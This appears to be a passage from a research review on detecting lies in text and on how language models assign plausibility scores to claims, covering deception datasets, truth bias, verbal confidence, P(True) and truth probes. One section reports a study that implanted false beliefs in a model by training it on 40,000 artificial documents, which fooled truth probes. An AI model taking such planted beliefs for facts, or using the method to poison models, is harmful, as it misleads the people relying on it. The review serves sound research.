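The classifiers then judged texts on topics that had not appeared in training. The last column shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small language model that was given a prompt but no training on the task.

| Dataset | Logistic regression on word features | Fine-tuned neural model | Mistral-7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecOp | 74% | 78% | 62% |
| Open-Domain | 58% | 72% | 71% |
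| Intention | 62% | 70% | 57% |
| Cross-Cultural | 59% | 62% | 49% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| DeFaBel, second German | 53% | 55% | 46% |

On the first German collection, the fine-tuned model classified all 203 test texts as lies. Its accuracy was 57 percent because 57 percent of the texts were lies.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from artifacts of data collection, meaning patterns in a particular dataset that happened to match the labels. If lying changed people's wording in a consistent way, some of that change should have appeared even when the same people wrote both the truthful and the deceptive texts.

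### How far the DeFaBel result reaches

The missing cues could easily have been present at their usual size and failed the significance test. With 804 texts and a correction for some 60 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to count as significant. The average cue in Hartwig and Bond's review had a correlation with lying of only 0.09, and the 0.26 standard deviations from computer-counted cues correspond to a correlation of about 0.13.

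The classifiers are more informative because they can add up many weak cues. Their 53 percent accuracy on the English test set could be off by eight points in either direction, since the set has only 150 texts. But when they were repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the 654 training texts and tested on the remaining tenth, they scored between 48 and 52 percent. That makes a true accuracy of 60 percent unlikely, though 55 percent is still possible. Too little training data probably doesn't explain the low scores, since classifiers reached 65 to 70 percent with 800 texts in the same kind of test on Cross-Cultural.

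"Artifact" may not be the right word for all of these cues. It fits the hotel reviews, where the honest and fake texts came from different places. But in DecOp, people who gave their real opinion wrote more and said "I" more often, possibly because people have more to say about what they actually think. That would be a real effect of lying, even though it disappears when the task changes. DeFaBel shows convincingly that the cues don't carry over to other tasks, but they may still have been real where researchers found them.

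Either way, a cue that works only for opinions about euthanasia is of little use to someone screening claims from strangers, because the screener doesn't know which task the writer had in mind.

#### Low stakes and persuasive writing

Another objection is that DeFaBel's writers had little reason to feel like liars. The researchers told them which side to argue, and no one would suffer if a reader believed something false about camels. The writers probably felt little of the fear or mental strain that may give liars away.

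Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that DeFaBel differs from the older datasets because it asked writers to persuade. A writer trying to convince someone will produce a fluent, organised case for either side, as debaters routinely do without lying. They think persuasive writing therefore helps liars hide their deception. This is a better explanation than low stakes, which can't account for the difference because the stakes were low in all the datasets.

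They also say that their findings may not extend to high-stakes lies, for which the evidence is mixed. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, transcribed 150 rounds of a 1950s television game in which two impostors and one real person all claimed to be the same person, such as a mountaineer. The contestants shared $250 for every judge who picked the wrong one. The judges, who could see and question the contestants, were right 41.3 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for guessing. GPT-4 read the transcripts and was right 34.7 percent of the time. The liars weren't easy to spot even with money at stake, though the test was unusually hard because the real person also gained when the judges were fooled.

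Court testimony gives the opposite result. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports that Miah and colleagues (2025) found models such as GPT-4o judged transcripts from real trials with nearly 80 percent accuracy, but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. This could be because fear makes liars in court easier to detect. But the trial labels depend partly on the verdicts, and a court is more likely to rule against someone whose story sounds implausible. A model that is also more likely to label implausible stories as lies would then agree with the trial labels even when the court was wrong.

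DeFaBel represents the kind of text that matters most for plausibility scores, in which a writer has time to revise, wants to be believed and argues for a true or false claim without hedging. It is probably the best available evidence that wording alone does little to distinguish confident falsehoods of this kind from truths. It doesn't represent lying in general, since a suspect under interrogation may well write or speak differently from a volunteer writing an essay.

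### Asking a language model who is lying

Researchers can give a language model a text and ask whether the author is lying, without providing labelled examples. Unlike a word counter, the model may have information about whether the claim is true. That information doesn't necessarily help, because lying depends on what the author believes, and the author may be mistaken.

Velutharambath and colleagues told the models in their prompt that intention mattered more than accuracy. On the English DeFaBel test set, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 84 percent of the honest texts and 91 percent of the deceptive ones, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly all the texts.

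They also asked the models to give reasons. When Mistral-7B wrongly accepted a deceptive text, it often cited an honest tone, a coherent account or accurate facts. When it wrongly rejected an honest one, the most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. It had mostly judged whether the text was plausible rather than whether the writer was honest.

Mistral-7B wasn't good at that question either. Four of the arguments were about whether camels' humps store water or fat, with one sincere and one insincere writer on each side. The model accepted all four. It praised one of the arguments for water for its "clear and accurate explanation" and credited it with debunking the misconception that humps store only fat. The writer had presented the false claim as a correction, and the model accepted it as one. Mistral-7B is small and dated, so a current model would very likely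 know that humps store fat, but it would then accept the insincere writer's argument for fat along with the sincere one.

#### From 99 percent truthful to something more mixed

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), the first comparison with human judges, found an extreme truth bias in language models. People called 59 to 64 percent of statements truthful, while the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, called 67 to 99 percent truthful, depending on the prompt. The models caught about 1 percent of lies with a neutral prompt and 45 percent when told that half the statements were lies.

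Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models. They gave each model 100 honest and 100 fake reviews from the hotel collection, using three prompts: a neutral question, a warning that the text might be deceptive, and a statement that half the texts were deceptive. On average, the models trained to reason step by step before answering called 59 percent of the reviews truthful, compared with 71 percent for the other models.

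They suggest that reasoning interrupts a model's tendency to believe what it reads, but the individual results don't fit that very well. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 79 percent of the reviews truthful, compared with 55 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart V3. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, identified only 7 percent of the fake reviews with the neutral prompt.

The best score was 74.5 percent, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI but without the reasoning step, looked hopeless by comparison and scored 54.5 to 62 percent. Much of the difference disappears when d′ replaces accuracy as the measure:

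| Model and prompt | Honest reviews accepted | Fake reviews accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, neutral | 99% | 90% | 54.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, warned | 98% | 88% | 55% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1, told half are fake | 97% | 73% | 62% | 1.3 |
| o3, neutral | 75% | 41% | 67% | 0.9 |
| o3, warned | 74% | 25% | 74.5% | 1.3 |
| o3, told half are fake | 74% | 40% | 67% | 0.9 |

The two models have almost the same d′ when averaged over the three prompts. GPT-4.1 seems to have distinguished honest from fake reviews about as well as o3 did, but it called a review fake only when the signs were very strong. The d′ values for GPT-4.1 are rough because they depend on one to three honest reviews that it rejected. Still, a "yes" or "no" from a truth-biased model can hide a useful ranking, which asking for a number might recover.

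The ranking may not measure lie detection, because it is based on the hotel reviews with the mismatched sources, and a model may have recognised the work of paid writers. The reviews have also been public since 2011 and could have been in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues think this had a negligible effect, but they didn't test it.

#### When the bias reverses

Models don't always tend to believe people. Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judged from video or audio whether people were lying. It did best when people described their feelings about friends, with 57.7 percent accuracy and a clear bias toward believing them. In interviews with people suspected of cheating, it was heavily biased toward judging that they were lying.

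In one of the experiments described in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Michigan State University, the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of the lies and 19.5 percent of the truths. Its d′ was about 0.2, the same as for human judges.

A bias like that greatly lowers accuracy when most people are honest. When Markowitz and Levine set the share of liars at a realistic level in one set of interviews, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent. Human judges score above 70 percent on those interviews.

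Prompts can also change how often a model calls texts deceptive without improving its judgment. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked small models to reason step by step, the models began calling too many texts deceptive instead of too few. The larger versions again labeled most texts truthful. On DeFaBel, neither step-by-step prompting nor larger size brought the models much above chance.

#### Newer models

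Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study is the most useful check on whether these results still hold. It covers two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as well as the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 statements from five datasets, including the hotel reviews, trial testimony and interviews about cheating.

The study also tested whether expert writing on deception would help the models. For each of seven theories of deception, the models could look up relevant passages from the main publications before answering. Levine's own truth-default theory was one of the seven, so he took no part in building the system or analysing the results.

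Over 39,200 judgments, the models' accuracy was 54.5 percent with the passages and 54.6 percent without them. But with passages on truth-default theory, which says that people are mostly honest, the models called 88.1 percent of the statements truthful. With passages on the verifiability approach, which says that liars avoid details anyone could check, they called only 32.2 percent truthful. The passages evidently changed how suspicious the models were overall, without helping them tell which statements were lies.

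Without any passages, the models called 59.7 percent of the statements truthful. Calling nearly every statement truthful, as models did in 2023, is therefore no longer typical, and current models favor that answer about as much as people do. They have improved much less at picking out liars. If half the statements were lies, an accuracy of 54.6 percent with that bias gives a d′ of 0.24, the same as the average Bond and DePaulo found for people.

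One of the four models could have scored higher than that average, and none of them was trained for the task. Fine-tuning on lies of the right kind would probably help, as it does on the older datasets, but it may not help on texts like DeFaBel's, where the fine-tuned models did no better than the prompted ones.

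## How a language model turns a claim into a plausibility score

A yes-or-no answer can hide how plausible a language model rates a claim, so researchers look for a number instead. They have four main ways to get one: measure the probability the model assigns to the claim's words, measure the probability it assigns to the answer "True" when asked about the claim, ask it to state its confidence, or train a small classifier on its internal activity.

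The same sentence can get four different scores, because each method responds to something besides truth.

### Four scores for one sentence

The examples below use the true claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent and a false version with the figure changed to 16.4 percent. The probabilities in these examples are invented.

#### Average log-probability

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To score a finished sentence, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually appears and averages the logarithms. Researchers often convert the average into perplexity, which Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, define as follows:

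$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right\}$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Suppose the sentence has 12 tokens and the two versions differ only in "11" and "16". A model that has learned the statistic might give "11" a probability of 0.30 and "16" a probability of 0.02. If the log probabilities of the other eleven tokens add up to −18 in both versions, the true sentence has a perplexity of 5.0 and the false one 6.2, so the score ranks them correctly.

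But only one of the twelve tokens states the fact. If slightly awkward wording in the true sentence lowered the total for the other tokens from −18 to −22, its perplexity would rise to 6.9, and the false sentence would score as more plausible. The fact also affects the score less in longer text. The choice between "11" and "16" changes the average logarithm by 0.23 in a 12-token sentence but by only 0.05 in a 60-token paragraph.

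Rare names and unusual topics also raise perplexity, while a popular misconception may lower it because people repeat it often. The score therefore works best on short answers to a question, where most of the tokens express the fact.

#### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the second method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The prompt contains the claim and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token, usually as a share of the total for the two permitted answers:

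$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.42 and "False" 0.28, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. Another claim might score 0.99. The model would answer "True" to both, but the scores rank the second claim as more plausible.

Unlike perplexity, P(True) doesn't directly penalise a claim for containing unlikely words, because it uses only the probability of the answer token. But it does depend on the prompt, so a different question or set of examples could change the score. Haller and colleagues put six worked examples before each claim. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

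#### Verbal confidence

Anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply is still a prediction of the next token, so if the model always gives its likeliest answer, the score is:

$$s = \frac{1}{100}\,\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid \text{claim and question})$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible numbers. If 85 is slightly more likely than 90, the model says 85 and the score is 0.85.

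Models learned to express confidence from people and, like people, tend to use round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate how long people would live and how likely each estimate was to be close. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five in 91 percent of their confidence ratings, compared with 61 percent for models trained to reason before answering. Rounding gives some true and false claims the same score.

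#### Truth probes

The fourth method bypasses the model's answers. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. A truth probe is a classifier that learns from the activations for statements already labelled true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use logistic regression:

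$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The activations at the end of the statement are $h$, their average over the training statements is $\mu$, and $w$ holds one learned weight for each activation. A weighted sum of 1.2 gives a score of 0.77, and a sum of −1.2 gives 0.23. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because statements further along it receive higher scores.

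In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues compare several kinds of probe, including support vector machines and small neural networks. A support vector machine doesn't produce a probability on its own, so they fit a formula to convert its output into one.

Training a probe can take little data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses only fifty questions with their answers and reaches an AUROC of 0.693 at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, well above the paper's log-probability baseline.

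A truth probe is mathematically the same kind of classifier as one that tries to detect lies by counting words. Its advantage is that its inputs, the model's activations, can reflect facts the model has learned. But like the word-count classifier, it can learn to rely on anything that happens to accompany truth in its training statements.

### Is verbal confidence just fluency?

Verbal confidence could simply be log-probability put into words. A model that gave its answer a high probability would then report high confidence, and the stated confidence would have all the faults of perplexity. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind, mainly on the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions in a few words and then chose a confidence category, without writing out its reasoning.

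Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38 percent. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the figure was about 75 percent at that line break and about 20 percent at the position just before the answer. In both comparisons, stated confidence is more closely related to what happens after the model produces its answer than to how easily it produced it.

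A correlation can't show that the model uses those activations, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed them:

- They shifted the activations at the line break in the direction typical of high or low confidence, and the stated confidence rose or fell. The same change one token later did nothing.
- They replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. Stated confidence moved towards its level for that other question, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same.
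- They prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence. This changed about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, preventing it from looking back at the line break changed about 21 percent.

The model apparently evaluates an answer as soon as it completes it, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieves the result later. Kumaran and colleagues found much the same mechanism in two other models and on mathematical and academic questions. These findings are fairly strong evidence that verbal confidence isn't just a report of token probabilities.

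In the same experiment, verbal confidence was worse than the answer's average log-probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The extra information in verbal confidence helped explain what the model would say, but it didn't help predict whether the answer was right.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fluency in the everyday sense, because the answers were only a few words long, contained no hedges, and hardly differed in polish. Verbal confidence could still rise when a paragraph is well written, even if it is largely independent of token probabilities.

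#### When the right answer lowers confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model states more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. They replaced a model's wrong answers with the correct ones, left the rest of each conversation unchanged, and asked for its confidence again. If the model's confidence depended on correctness, it should have risen.

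To detect small changes, they measured how strongly the model preferred high numbers to low ones:

$$D = \operatorname{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{high}} z_c \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{low}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score the model gives to the number $c$ before converting scores into probabilities. The high numbers run from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. Changes in $D$ correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in one model and 0.73 in the other.

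Confidence rose for some questions, barely changed for others, and fell sharply for a third group. For the last group, the model had been more confident in its own mistake than in the right answer, as expected if it had learned something false. But the fall doesn't show that confidence depended on whether the answer was true, because an unfamiliar answer might lower it whether it was right or wrong.

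Zhao and colleagues used the third group to find the parts of the network that inflate confidence. These parts were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across all three sets of questions. On one set of questions, adjusting their activity cut the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B.

The second result is probably less good than it looks, because even a score that hardly varies can have a calibration error near zero. In Llama, a gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error (0.06) but produced a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). This would happen if the stronger adjustment had reduced the differences between the answers' scores.

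Both models are small, with about three billion parameters, although a partial check on a seven-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The circuit also comes only from cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the right answer lowered its confidence, so it may explain those mistakes without explaining verbal confidence in general.

### Why confidence runs too high

If a multiple-choice question has four options and exactly one is right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100 percent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) checked this with six open models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They presented each option in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

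The scores for the four options added up to between 198 and 315 percent on average, depending on the method, when each option appeared as the model's own reply, and to between 135 and 243 percent when it appeared in the user's message. The highest totals correspond to an average confidence of 79 percent in options presented as the model's own and 61 percent in those presented as the user's, although only a quarter of the options were right.

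The model hadn't chosen most of the answers that the prompt attributed to it. Attributing an answer to the model instead of the user still raised the model's confidence by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, showed the same bias, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

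Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an answer as the user's when asking a model to score it. Someone who pastes a stranger's article into a chatbot already does this. The bias is more likely to cause trouble when a model checks its own draft, or when a grading system leaves the text among the model's replies.

Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. With P(True), the calibration error was 0.04 for the raw version of Gemma 3 27B and 0.32 for the chatbot version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.11. Stated percentages were less well calibrated than P(True) in all six chatbots, with errors of 0.41 to 0.71, and were poorly calibrated even in the raw models.

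#### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues chose their main analyses in advance and registered them publicly, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025, were on average 88 percent confident in their answers and right 79 percent of the time. That average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Average confidence | Correct |
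|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| Guessing someone's age at death to within 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| Guessing someone's age at death to within 20 years | 81% | 92% |

The models were overconfident on the hard tasks and underconfident on the easy ones, as people tend to be. Their confidence varied with difficulty, but not nearly as much as their accuracy did. The life-expectancy test shows this best, because official mortality tables give the true probability of each guess being right and only the difficulty changes. On that test, the stated confidence of reasoning models correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

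A fixed confidence cut-off for screening claims will be too lenient on hard subjects and too strict on easy ones. A model's confidence may be about 90 percent on both law-school and science questions, even though it gets far more of the science questions right.

Michael and colleagues ran one test that is close to having a model judge someone else's claims. They gave each model a passage, a question and a ready-made answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Only 52 percent of the ready-made answers were correct.

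| Model | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 54% | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 89% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 0.45 |

The spread is very wide, so the choice of judge model can matter more than the wording of the claim. But neither column measures how well a model told right answers from wrong ones.

The test may also exaggerate overconfidence, since it presented the answers as the models' own. But the models could check each answer against the passage, which a judge model scoring plausibility alone can't do.

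### From a model's own answers to a stranger's claims

Most of these findings concern a model's confidence in its own answers, including Kumaran and colleagues' experiments and all but one of Michael and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues also started with the model's own answers but then replaced them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same answers under both labels, so their results are the most direct evidence about text the model doesn't treat as its own.

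Some of the mechanism probably carries over to text the model didn't write. Kumaran and colleagues fed the finished answers back to the model as ordinary text, which produces the same activations as writing them, so the model doesn't have to be composing an answer to evaluate it. But the model would have given those answers itself, and they appeared in its own part of the conversation. The results would apply to a stranger's text only if the model similarly evaluates words it would never have chosen.

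It would also have to do so on longer texts. A trivia answer makes one claim in a few words, while an article makes many claims and contains a lot of wording that doesn't affect whether they are true. A single score for the whole article may not reflect one false sentence.

A model's own mistakes also differ from other people's, because the model rated its own wrong answers likely enough to give. If it has mistakenly learned that the poverty rate was 16.4 percent, it will state that figure confidently. Other people's mistakes include many that the model would never make, and those should be easier for it to catch. An AUROC of 0.71 on a model's own answers may therefore understate how well it would judge other people's claims. This advantage will shrink if the writer chooses falsehoods because they sound plausible, and only tests on claims from outside sources can show how much of it remains.

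### Do truth probes find truth?

Research on truth probes mostly avoids this problem, because the probes score statements that the model didn't write. On a collection of simple true and false statements, Haller and colleagues' probes and P(True) both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B.

But true statements tend to have things in common besides being true. They may share certain words, mention things that often appear together, or resemble sentences from the model's training text. A probe could learn any of these instead of truth and still get a high score.

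#### Wording and word associations

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether wording alone could separate true statements from false ones by training a classifier only on short strings of letters and words from each statement. Without using a language model, the classifier was 97 to 99 percent accurate on two collections of statements comparing numbers. A probe's high accuracy on those collections is therefore very weak evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

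Wording didn't explain the more impressive results, in which a probe trained on one subject worked on another. Marks and Tegmark, who helped to popularise truth directions in 2023, trained probes on the number comparisons and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Their probes were 97 percent accurate, while Garg's classifier was 49 percent accurate. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated versions of the translation statements, the probes were 96 to 99 percent accurate and the classifier 50 percent.

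A probe might still be detecting which words usually appear together. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Among the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes from the fourth layer onwards were almost perfect on sentences without negation. On the negated sentences, probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

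This would happen if the probe had learned to detect whether a city and a country go together. It would give "Paris is not in France" a high score because Paris and France go together. Probes in the middle layers, however, handled negation well. Garg's result with negated translations is also evidence that word association isn't the complete explanation, since a probe that ignored "not" would have scored the true ones low and the false ones high.

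The failure in the early layers is worrying mainly because the usual test wouldn't reveal it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that if truth and some other property always go together in the training data, more data of the same kind can't show which of them a probe has learned. Finding out requires examples that have one property without the other.

#### Claims that need working out

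Truth probes work best when the model only has to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

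The prompt also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, turned the direction by almost 90 degrees. A probe trained with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

The models in this study had between two and nine billion parameters, and larger models can do more of the reasoning internally. With a small model, a probe might correctly classify the claim that the poverty rate was 11.4 percent but fail on "about one in nine Americans was poor in 2020", which means nearly the same thing.

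#### Familiar sentences

Haller and colleagues asked what happens when statements keep their meaning but look less like ordinary text. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

Both P(True) and the probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as perplexity rose. This happened in all four model families, although one small Gemma model barely changed, and it happened even with questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Translating the statements worsened the separation more than their perplexity would suggest, while negating them barely affected it.

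Any classifier will struggle with text unlike its training data, so Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version. With that cause ruled out, the information itself must have become harder to extract. However, the alterations, such as rewriting text in the style of Yoda, were rather artificial. Natural paraphrases would be a better test, but they are difficult to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

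The results show that probes' scores become less informative when the wording is unfamiliar, not that probes mistake familiar sentences for true ones. This can be nearly as bad for a clumsily written true claim, because its score may no longer distinguish it from a clumsily written false one.

#### Implanted falsehoods

A probe that followed a model's knowledge perfectly would still reproduce the model's mistakes. Testing how far this goes requires a model that has learned a known falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced such models in *Believe It or Not* by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that treated a falsehood as fact. One set of documents said that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

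For most of the implanted falsehoods, ordinary truth probes trained on general-knowledge questions usually classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The probes evidently detected what the model had learned to treat as true, so they are useful only as far as the model is right.

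Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained probes to separate the false facts from everything else. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date. Those were the most plausible falsehoods in the test.

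Even the successes are hard to interpret, because the artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. The stricter probes may have detected traces of that style rather than a judgment by the model that the claims were implausible.

Slocum and colleagues got a similar result without retraining the model, by putting a persuasive description of each falsehood at the start of the conversation. The ordinary probes again scored most of the falsehoods as true, even though the model often abandoned them when another model argued against them.

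## Accuracy on claims the model has facts about and claims it does not

Most of the claims in the experiments above were about facts a language model could have learned in training, such as which country a city is in. A judge model that screens real claims will also have to score claims about obscure people, claims about last week's news and mistakes that many people repeat. Its plausibility score doesn't show whether the model learned anything about the subject in training.

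### Fact-checking from memory

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested how far a model can get with stored knowledge alone. In their task, the model receives one claim, with no search results, no surrounding text and no hint of who wrote it. It has to produce a score that approximates the probability that the claim is true:

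$$s \approx P(\text{true} \mid y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The $y$ values are the claim's tokens. The comparison covered 18 methods and about 52,700 claims from nine datasets, using three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini.

Averaged over datasets and models, the probability of the claim's words gave an AUROC of 0.69, and perplexity gave 0.68. Asking the model for a verdict, after a sentence or two of explanation, gave 0.72. The best classifier trained on activations, Vazhentsev and colleagues' own INTRA, reached 0.73. INTRA learns how much weight to give each token and each of the network's middle layers, whereas many earlier probes used a single layer.

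The differences between the better methods are small, and their ranking changes from model to model. On Phi-4-mini, a much simpler probe beat INTRA by 0.73 to 0.70. The verbal method may be better than it looks, because the prompt asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the score was just that verdict, many pairs of claims would have tied.

Using a larger model helped far more than using a more sophisticated score. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 0.84 from memory, 12 points above the small models' verdicts. Current models probably store more facts.

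The results vary widely by kind of claim, which the averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC of several scores from Llama 3.1 8B on four of the datasets, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| Score | Cities and countries | Trivia, famous to obscure | Fact-checked claims, English | Fact-checked claims, 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.942 | 0.733 | 0.574 | 0.576 |
| Verdict from memory | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.629 | 0.519 |
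| INTRA | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| Verdict with search results | 0.984 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 0.995 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.628 |

Sentences such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" are no longer much of a test. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have reused these template datasets so often that the models have seen them and the methods have been tuned to them. A method that scores 0.99 on cities may perform close to chance on claims that someone wanted others to believe.

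INTRA's score of 0.893 on trivia also calls for caution, because INTRA was trained on other trivia from the same source. Llama had answered the questions, and another model turned its right and wrong answers into statements. The test set used different subjects and question templates from the training set, but its false claims were still the kind of mistakes Llama makes. On the fact-checked claims, INTRA's scores dropped to 0.67 and 0.57.

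### Famous and obscure subjects

The trivia dataset records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, and Vazhentsev and colleagues used these counts to divide the claims into five groups by popularity. The probability of a claim's words was a better guide to its truth when the subject was more popular. Both this score and perplexity failed on the rarest subjects, as expected, because they penalise unfamiliar names.

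The other scores followed different patterns. INTRA was the best method in all five groups. The verbal method did comparatively well on the rarest subjects but lost that advantage as popularity rose. A model with few facts about someone may still identify a poor guess, such as an unlikely nationality for someone with a Korean name, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

INTRA probably learned more than which names were rare, because it still did best among subjects of similar popularity. Llama presumably makes more mistakes about obscure people, so a classifier could learn that claims with unfamiliar names tend to be false, but that would help much less when the subjects are about equally well known.

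Two other datasets allow a rougher comparison between claims about popular Wikipedia subjects and claims about subjects that Wikipedia mostly doesn't cover. Both sets of claims come from long passages that language models wrote. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.87 on the popular subjects and 0.82 on the others, while Llama's verdicts scored 0.73 and 0.74. The larger model therefore did somewhat worse on obscure subjects and the smaller one did about the same, but the datasets also differ in which model wrote the passages and how researchers labelled the claims.

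### Claims that people wrote

The steepest drop in the table is from template sentences to claims that people made and fact-checkers investigated. On the English fact-checked claims, Llama's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.63 and Phi-4-mini's had 0.53. Even GPT-4.1 reached only 0.77. There were 349 claims, too few for differences of a few points between methods to mean much.

On claims in 25 languages, Llama was barely better than guessing, partly because the small models refused or did something similar on up to 58 percent of claims in languages other than English. Failures to answer don't explain why GPT-4.1 fell to 0.63.

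The most likely reason for the drop is how the false claims were produced. A template puts a city in the wrong country whether or not anyone would believe it. Fact-checkers choose claims that people do believe, often about a single speech, photograph or week of statistics. These claims are much more like the confident falsehoods that a plausibility score has to detect.

Accuracy on real social media posts can be harder to interpret. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues compared older OpenAI models with student annotators. The best model was right 67.2 percent of the time and the students 70.1 percent. But 88 percent of the posts were misinformation, so labelling every post false would have been more accurate than both.

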